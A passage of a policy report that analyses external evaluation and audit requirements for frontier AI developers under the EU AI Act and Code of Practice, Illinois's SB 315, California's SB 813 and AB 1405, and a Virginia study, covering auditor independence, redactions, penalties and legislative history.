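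SecureBio's report covers only biological risk. OpenAI would need other outside evaluators, or a valid exemption, for cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The earlier GPT-6 Astra underwent outside alignment tests, a kind of testing relevant to loss of control. A company's complete account of who tested what, and of any exemption it claimed, belongs in its Model Report, which the public does not see in full.

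By signing the Code, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also committed to search for an evaluator and to justify any failure to use one. These commitments go beyond the loose promises in their own policies.

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission told signatories that during the first year it would treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

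These fines are for breaking the Act, and the Code is not a law. A signatory that skipped outside testing without a valid exemption could no longer cite the Code as evidence of compliance on that point. To fine it, the Commission would probably still have to show that the company's evaluation fell short of Article 55, and the company could reply that Recital 114 allows internal testing. The Commission would have a stronger case if the internal tests were poor, or if the company had misled the AI Office about its search for an evaluator. It would be simpler to fine a company for refusing the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92, because the Act specifically provides for fines for that refusal.

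Enforcement also depends on staff who can tell whether two models are "similarly safe" or whether a company rejected a competent evaluator. When the final Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called the AI Office's staff exceptional but too few. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended that the Commission recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading researchers directly, hiring faster and paying much more than government normally does.

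## Illinois's mandatory annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year to check its compliance, but the Act does not require anyone outside the company to test a model.

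The audit is the main difference between the Illinois Act and California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the duty has "no analog in California or New York law". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws.

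### What the auditor checks

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance "with the requirements of this Section", meaning all of section 10. That section largely repeats SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, false statements and redactions.

The developer writes its own framework. The Act requires it to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor can report that the developer skipped a topic or broke a promise, but has no legal basis for reporting that a promise was too weak. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this limit. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company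 could do everything its framework promises and pass its audit while its model is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants the next step to be more external evaluation of the models' risks, including judgments about when a model is ready for release.

The auditor verifies the company's compliance, not the model's safety, and could meet every requirement of the Act without prompting the model. Some summaries of the law obscure this. DLA Piper (2026) refers to third-party audits of AI models, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes "independent inspections of AI systems". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) more accurately calls the new element independent verification, as long as the reader understands that this means verification of compliance.

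Still, a thorough auditor could check more than paperwork. If a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every model, the auditor has to find out whether they did. The ban on false statements could extend the audit to the quality of the company's evidence. If a company announces that its model offers no meaningful help to someone making a pathogen, the auditor has to look at the evidence to judge whether that statement is materially false, and may find that the company's tests were too weak to support it. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which is a defense under the Act.

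The audit does not cover the Act's other sections, which include the duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor who found an unreported incident would have to mention it only if the company had also broken section 10, for example by ignoring the incident procedure in its framework.

### When the duty begins and who can do the work

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the Act's provisions take effect in 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect later.

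The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act does not set a deadline for completing the audit or define the period it covers. This matters most in the first year, because the duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who began work on January 1, 2028, would have no record of compliance to examine. Doing the work late in the year would make sense, but then the public might not see the first reports until 2029.

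Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The first phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to established rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting conclusions. Those rules do not explain how to tell whether a company has adequately tested a model for deception. The Act does not direct anyone to write standards for AI audits or any state body to approve auditors. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told a Senate committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. She was right about cases where a company's promises are vague, but much of the work is less subjective. For example, an auditor needs little judgment to establish whether a promised test took place before release.

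The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, this would admit a firm that once employed such an expert, even if nobody with that expertise works on the audit. A stricter earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), would have required the auditor to use at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in model safety when conducting the audit.

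A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define the term. It plainly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but other cases are harder:

- an accounting firm that earns $20 million a year advising the developer on tax
- a small evaluator that gets half its income from testing the developer's models
- a firm whose staff pension fund holds shares in the developer's parent company

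A broad reading would exclude all three and perhaps many of the large accounting firms. A narrow reading, limited to ownership, would allow at least the first two. The next sentence of the Act lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services", so the audit fee cannot be a disqualifying interest, but it is unclear whether "services" includes other work. The clause does not expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design.

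The developer also may not make any payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The rule does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business may still have an incentive to report favorably.

### Access and security protocols

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The clause does not mention staff interviews or use of the model, and it provides no way to settle disputes over what is necessary. An auditor who is refused a document can resign or note the refusal in the report, which must describe the information reviewed.

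The developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples include limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, a requirement to read documents on the company's premises, and confidentiality terms. Such rules are sensible for a set of questions about making a pathogen, but the Act does not limit the strictest protocols to the most sensitive material. If a developer applied them to every document, a good audit would be very difficult, because auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached their conclusions. An auditor's best response would be to cite the requirement to follow accepted auditing standards, and to decline the work if the restrictions made that impossible.

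### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must contain:

1. a statement on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
2. any material deviations, an explanation of each and its rationale, and recommendations for improving compliance
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to be responsible for compliance and given them the power to do the job
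4. a list of the people involved in the audit
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
6. the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The words "substantially" and "material" let the auditor decide which failures to report. If a company ran 19 of the 20 tests it had promised, the auditor might reasonably call this substantial compliance. But if the missing test was the one for biological weapons, the omission ought to count as material. Readers can't dispute the auditor's judgment if the report doesn't mention the missing test.

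The fourth, fifth and sixth parts have no equivalent in SB 1047, and they are among the best features of the Illinois law. They let readers judge the audit as well as the company. A clean result means less if the report shows that the auditors saw only summaries and had no technical staff. The law does not specify how deep the audit must go, so this information may be the main pressure on auditors to do more than the minimum.

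### Who gets to read it

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

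The developer makes the redactions. As under SB 53, it needs a permitted reason, such as protecting trade secrets or security, and must explain what it removed. It cannot lawfully remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. A summary that presented a highly critical report as favorable would probably break the ban on misleading statements about the developer's compliance.

The audit clause gives state officials no right to see more of the report than the public does. The agency and the Attorney General can request the report, but only "with redactions" made on the same grounds as in the published copy, so they should already have that version. California's SB 1047 would have given that state's Attorney General the unredacted report on request. The Illinois drafters seem to have expected the state to hold some unredacted reports, because another section exempts them from public records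 requests, but the Act does not explain how the state would get them. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but would first have to decide whether to sue based on the copy the company had redacted.

The next year's auditor is the only other person who can check the redactions. The rules on redaction are part of section 10, so the audit covers them, and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of published materials, including the previous audit report. This check is much weaker if the developer keeps the same auditor and the two agreed on the original redactions.

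The Act also does not require any official to read the audit reports, although the agency and the Attorney General must review the incident reports that companies send them.

### A company that qualifies on March 1, 2028

A company could qualify partway through a year by starting to train a frontier model or by being taken over by a larger company, but not through revenue alone, because the Act counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. For example, a company with revenue of $800 million in 2027 could qualify in March 2028 if it starts training its first frontier model on March 1.

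| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2028 | The company becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published framework at once |
| May 30, 2028 | The 90 days end and the audit duty begins |
| June 1, 2028 | The company hires an auditor (assumed) |
| September 1, 2028 | The auditor delivers the report (assumed) |
| October 1, 2028 | Last day to publish the summary and redacted report and send the redacted report to the state |
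| May 30, 2029 | The second year of the audit duty begins |

Only the publication deadline is firm, and it runs from the day the company receives the report. If the auditor did not finish until March 2029, the company could wait until April to publish. The company might also argue that "annually" gives it until May 2029 to hire its first auditor, though the 90-day rule would then serve little purpose. It could even dispute the starting date. The Act covers companies that "initiate" the training of a frontier model but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the company could argue that it did not qualify until its training run passed that threshold.

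The first audit might not cover much in any case. If the model was still in training that summer, the auditor would have a new framework and perhaps one summary of internal risks to read, but no transparency report.

### Penalties

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply to a developer that doesn't follow its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue.

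These sums are small next to the $500 million revenue threshold. A company just above it takes in $1 million in about 18 hours and $3 million in just over two days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $3 million in about half an hour.

The way the penalties add up could also discourage audits. Suppose a company has broken its framework in five ways. An honest audit report would describe all five, and if the Attorney General treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $13 million. If the company skipped the audit, the penalty for that would be at most $1 million the first time. It would still be liable for the five breaches, but the state would be much less likely to learn of them. Nor would the company be penalized for failing to publish a report, because the duty to publish begins only when it receives one. A well-known company would probably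 still get an audit if its rivals had completed theirs, but more to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

A company that misses an audit can still operate in Illinois. But starting in 2027, every large frontier developer must pay a fee and file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts before it can build, release or run a frontier model in the state. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The legislature could have required a current audit report in that filing.

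The Act sets no penalties for auditors, so one who signed a false report would have to be pursued under other laws.

### When a federal regime can take its place

Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the Illinois Act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must have incident-reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, though they need not require companies to report incidents to Illinois. They must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act. Finally, they must require independent third-party audits, under requirements substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter.

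A federal law that copied SB 53 would therefore not qualify, because it would not require audits. Developers would have to comply with both the federal law and the Illinois law unless Congress overrode the Illinois law, which section 17 cannot prevent. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 mentions audits, but it would probably not qualify either, because federal rules must require them.

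The audit condition requires federal audits to cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's audit does not directly cover incident reporting, which is in a different section, so a federal law that copied the Illinois audit clause word for word could arguably fail the condition. The agency would be unlikely to read the section so strictly.

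A developer that chooses this route must declare its intent to the agency. After that, failing to meet the federal requirements also violates the Illinois Act, so Illinois could penalize a company for skipping a federal audit even if federal officials did nothing.

### How the audit entered the bill

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's first bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), SB 3312, did not require an audit. It was introduced in the Illinois General Assembly on February 3 and followed California's law so closely that one provision still referred to incident reports to "the State of California". It never got out of committee. SB 3261, also from February, contained an audit clause.

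In May, Edly-Allen replaced the entire text of SB 315, a bill filed in January 2025. The first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, combined the framework duties from SB 3312 with an audit clause much like SB 1047's. It set no qualifications for auditors. Two days later, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois. The second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, rewrote the audit clause into its final form.

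| Subject | SB 3261 (February) | First amendment (May 11) | Second amendment (May 19) and the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor | "Reputable", with compliance and technical experts on the audit | No qualifications | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest; no pay tied to results |
| Scope | The developer's own plan, its clarity, redactions and possible false statements | All of section 10 | All of section 10 |
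| Failures to report | Any instance | Any identified instance | Material deviations |
| What the public gets | Nothing | Redacted report, no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| What the state can see | Unredacted report | Report redacted only where federal law requires | Report with the developer's redactions |

The final text also drops a useful requirement from SB 3261 that the auditor report where the developer's plan was too unclear to judge compliance. The auditor can still recommend better "policies and processes".

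Two more amendments followed, and neither changed the audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate adopted all four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the May changes reflected requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not specify who asked for what. Most of the changes improved the clause. Auditors needed qualifications, and an extra year gives firms time to hire people who understand the work. The reduction in the state's access is much harder to defend. The main risk of giving officials an unredacted report is that it might become public, and the same amendment addressed this by exempting such reports from public records requests.

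### Support and opposition

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support shows that two leading developers could accept an annual compliance audit, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept mandatory outside testing of their models. Dougherty reports that the companies had pushed for a federal framework because they worried about inconsistent state rules. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction by aligning their laws. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

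Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, used the same goal of alignment to argue against the audit, saying it broke the principle that the three states would follow one framework in the first year of such laws. That complaint is fair, since the audit is the largest difference between the three states' laws. His other objection, that audits are an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, is weak because only companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million can be required to have one. Kudon replied that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company of that size could easily afford an audit costing around $1 million.

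Kudon also worried that the law could cover small companies that adapt other developers' models. The last Senate amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 21, may have made this more likely. It deleted a passage explaining when someone who modifies a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. However, these small companies would owe only the lighter duties, such as basic transparency reports and incident reports.

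At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. President Trump had earlier issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI, but Illinois legislators said they went ahead because the federal government had not acted. All five votes against the bill came from Republican senators, though Republican leaders in both chambers joined as sponsors.

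Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but said its requirements were modest for a technology whose own developers seem unable to predict or control it reliably. He worries that a low standard could become permanent instead of leading to stronger rules. Section 17 gives some reason for this concern because it makes a similar audit a condition of replacing the state's rules with federal ones. That condition prevents Congress from offering companies a substitute with no audit, but it gives Congress no reason to require outside testing of the models.

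Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws now form a single system. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. The Illinois audit could matter in all three states because a developer will probably publish one framework to satisfy all three laws, and failing to follow it violates each of them. If an Illinois auditor reports publicly that a company broke its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could use the report as a reason to investigate.

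## California's approval and registration of AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who evaluate AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognize expert evaluators as independent verification organizations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who sells certain compliance audits to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an evaluator. The requirements apply to auditors and to the agency that oversees them, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements". Both laws cover AI in general, not just frontier models.

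### The idea behind designated evaluators

Readers of an outside evaluation often cannot tell whether the evaluator was competent. Legislators could write technical standards into law, but these might be out of date before they took effect. The IVO model tries to solve both problems by having the state choose private organizations with the right expertise. Those organizations work out how to assess AI systems and update their methods as the technology changes.

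Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813, compares IVOs to the private board that sets US accounting standards and to LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The accounting comparison is imperfect because the board writes standards and leaves audits to others, while Fathom's original plan would have let the same organization set the requirements and certify the companies that met them.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) sets out the main danger of this arrangement, which is that certifiers have a reason to lower their standards if they compete for clients. The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to be designated. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

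### What the state must do by 2028

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the criteria, and documents that let the agency check its claims. It must also describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency will need staff who can judge these methods, but the law does not require it to hire any.

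In writing the criteria, the agency must look at existing standards and consider at least four things about an applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation" and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

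The words "in operation" suggest systems already in use, but much of the most useful testing of frontier models happens before release. The list is only a minimum, so the agency could also write criteria for pre-release testing.

The procedures for suspending and removing IVOs must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an evaluator may hold unreleased models or detailed questions about weapons. SB 813 sets no fines, so the worst penalty under it is loss of the designation.

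The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to shape the rules around its own products, but all the companies have an interest in assessments that are cheap and easy to pass. The law does not specify how many seats go to safety experts and how many to company engineers.

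The 2028 deadline applies only to the rules. The law sets no deadline for designating an IVO and does not expressly require the agency to designate any, so the first designation could come well after January 2028.

SB 813 also leaves unclear whether an organization that only tests models could become an IVO. It defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who carries out compliance audits for others. But under a later clause, an IVO does not have to audit compliance to register with the agency. That clause would make little sense if testers were excluded, and testers are the most likely to have the risk-assessment expertise that the designation is supposed to recognize. The agency should settle the question in its criteria.

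### Payment, independence and annual reports

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The IVO must not depend on the company or its affiliates for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control.

This wording closely matches the definition of an independent evaluator in the EU Code of Practice, except that the Code also rules out financial dependence. California instead asks an IVO to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment, so it would not automatically exclude an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government funding or a shared pool of money to keep evaluators financially independent of any single developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and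 Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). SB 813 does not create such a fund, but the agency could reduce financial dependence by limiting the share of an IVO's income from any one client.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize its standards and methods and disclose any changes to the information in its application and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact sensitive material on the same terms as a developer under SB 53.

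The report does not have to say how many companies the IVO assessed or what it found. The 2025 version of the bill would have required reporting of the combined results of certification assessments, any remedies the certifier had ordered, and whether companies had carried them out. Without such information, legislators will struggle to tell a demanding IVO from one that approves every company.

### From legal immunity to a piece of evidence

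In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, SB 813 makes the performance of an audit under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can cite the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The injured person can reply that the audit was too narrow, that the product had changed since, or that the developer ignored the auditor's advice. Because the clause covers the performance of an audit whatever its result, an injured person could also rely on an audit that found problems the developer never fixed.

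The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO, only that the standard be "identified under this chapter". That requirement could cause disputes because the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs but has no clear duty to publish a list of the standards it has identified.

McNerney's first version would have given developers much more.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve evaluators | What approved evaluators would do | Effect on a lawsuit |
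|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Set requirements and certify models and applications | Complete defense for a certified product, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The same | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Set requirements and certify models and applications | No special effect |
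| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Assess whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum | No special effect until July amendments added the clause on relevance |
| Final law | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, with no official power to certify | Relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order drugs. The agent orders the wrong dose, a patient is injured, and the patient sues the hospital and the developer. Under the March 2025 text, certification would have protected both, even if the hospital's staff had noticed serious errors and kept using the agent. Under the May text, described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), only the developer would have had any protection. The court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the patient produced evidence to the contrary, such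 as emails showing that the developer knew about the fault. Under the final law, an audit is one fact for the court to weigh along with the emails.

#### Why the protection disappeared

McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with the weaker presumption because the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to immunity. The committee argued that immunity would remove a company's financial reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. Immunity might even discourage companies that use AI from investigating a certified product, because knowledge of a fault could later help to prove intentional misconduct.

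The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and McNerney removed the presumption when revising it in January 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the removal, but opposition is the most likely one. Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so a certificate needed no special legal force. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute had urged McNerney to remove the protection altogether. By July 2026, the only registered opponents were business groups.

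Removing the protection also removed the main reason for a developer to pay for certification. TechNet complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that trust from customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. That is plausible for a small company selling software to hospitals, but less so for a frontier developer whose products already sell well. Still, weak demand for IVOs is a smaller problem than leaving injured people without compensation because a private certifier made a mistake.

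#### Why the commission disappeared

The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for going well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, and pointed out that established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice or closer to regulation.

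The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested more staff or specialist working groups. The final law goes further and drops both the commission and the two sets of standards. The agency instead identifies existing standards with help from working groups, which largely addresses the chamber's objection about expertise. On August 30, the Assembly passed this version 67 to 6 and the Senate approved it 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

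In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney said that the law carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group "by establishing independent, third-party evaluations". This overstates the law's effect, because it makes a credible evaluator easier to find but does not cause any evaluation to happen. An IVO that a developer pays would also not be a third party under the expert group's definition.

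### Who must register under AB 1405

AB 1405 is stricter than SB 813 because auditors cannot opt out of it. From January 1, 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). By then, the Government Operations Agency must have opened an online registry, set annual fees that do no more than cover its costs, and created a way for people to report misconduct.

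A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and that are necessary to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, so an auditor hired to check whether it has done so would have to register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the ban as covering any AI audit, which is too broad.

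Someone who only tests models does not normally need to register. If a developer hires a biologist to find out whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen, the biologist is examining the model, not the company's controls. Whether an evaluator must register is less clear when the test concerns a safeguard. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and hires a firm to confirm that the filter works as promised. The filter is arguably a system that the developer needs in order to comply with SB 53, so the firm could be carrying out a covered audit. Many evaluators test models both with and without such filters, and the agency should use its power to write regulations to clarify whether they must register.

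The legislature probably did not intend the ban to cover a company's internal auditors, or a watchdog group that checks a company's compliance without being asked, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Read literally, though, the ban could cover them too.

An audit required by Illinois could also count as a covered audit in California. If a developer uses one framework in both states, the Illinois auditor may examine controls that California law also requires. But AB 1405 says that it should not impede or delay an audit required by another statute that took effect earlier, and the Illinois duty begins a year before California's registry. An auditor who works with developers in California would be wise to register anyway.

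### What registered auditors must disclose

Each auditor must give the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, its certifications, and a description (up to 500 words) of its services. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. The agency publishes all this, although the auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. If a material detail changes, the auditor has 90 days to update it.

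Registration requires no exam, and the law does not expressly let the agency reject an applicant whose methods look poor. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. A customer who wants evidence of quality would need to look for an IVO designation or read and judge the procedures.

After a covered audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report on the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, whether the company has followed its internal safety protocols, and ways to fix any deficiencies. The auditor must also describe what it did not examine and any material gaps in the evidence or access provided. This last requirement is valuable because a company cannot withhold important documents without the auditor having to report the gap. But the report goes only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it or send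 it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

### Conflicts of interest and false statements

The final text of AB 1405 has detailed rules on conflicts:

- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count.
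- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it helped to design for the company.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The people conducting an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

The ban on auditors evaluating their own work fills an important gap in the Illinois law. The rule on job offers is weaker than in the 2025 version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Now an auditor can accept a job the day after finishing, as long as the two sides did not discuss it during the audit. An auditor who hopes for an offer still has a reason to be lenient, even if no one mentions a job during the audit.

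The 2025 version also prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report and limited when they could disclose a company's confidential information, but neither rule is in the final law. A deliberately false report would almost certainly still be a violation, because auditors must use objective and impartial judgment in reporting their findings and sign a statement that they conducted the audit according to the law. Companies will have to protect their confidential information mainly through contracts.

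Licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy AB 1405's rules on independence and competence by following their profession's own standards. Doing so also satisfies its rules on reports if they cover the required subjects. This spares them duplicate rules and may bring experienced firms into the market quickly. But an accountant who knows internal controls well may know very little about testing a model for deception, so the agency will have to rely on the profession to require technical expertise.

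### Misconduct reports and penalties

Any individual can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the agency, which may investigate and share the report with other state agencies. The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered, plus 10 years. If an auditor's employees have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, the auditor may not stop them from reporting it to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so.

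If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against licensed accountants.

AB 1405 contains no fines, while the vetoed SB 1047 included civil penalties for auditors. Removal from the register would be a severe punishment for a firm that only audits AI, because it could no longer sell covered audits in the state. It might have little effect on a large consulting firm with many other sources of income.

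The law is weakest against people who audit without ever registering. They have no registration to lose, the agency can investigate only registered auditors, and the law sets no penalty for conducting a covered audit without registration. The Attorney General could presumably sue under general laws against unlawful business practices, but a modest fine for unregistered auditing would have been simpler.

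### The objection that standards do not exist yet

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology industry groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources for such complex work. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that industry opponents feared costly and inconsistent audits that would damage trust in both AI and auditing. They wanted the state to first encourage voluntary outside assessments or self-assessments.

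This is a better argument against requiring audits than against registering auditors. The opponents described AB 1405 as a mandatory auditing regime, but even the 2025 version applied only when another state law required an audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the letter to argue for legislation. It concluded that the main obstacle to independent oversight was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, which standards apply, and how to ensure that auditors are independent, competent and accountable, rather than a lack of interest.

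The reply is convincing on professional conduct. The letter asked for auditors who were independent and answerable for misconduct, and AB 1405 goes some way toward providing them. The reply is less convincing on technical standards, because neither law creates any. Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that there may be none for some AI systems. The legislature also moved the start of registration from 2027 to 2029, giving standards bodies two more years. SB 813, which makes assessments voluntary, is fairly close to what the industry groups said they wanted in 2025.

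### Virginia's study and other states

Virginia is considering whether to license IVOs. HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the question and recommend legislation, with either an existing or a new agency issuing the licenses. HB 797 itself does not license anyone or require companies to be audited. The Transparency Coalition, which supported both California bills, expects legislators to have a bill to consider in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The commission could recommend making a license either a mark of quality, like designation in California, or a requirement for doing the work at all.

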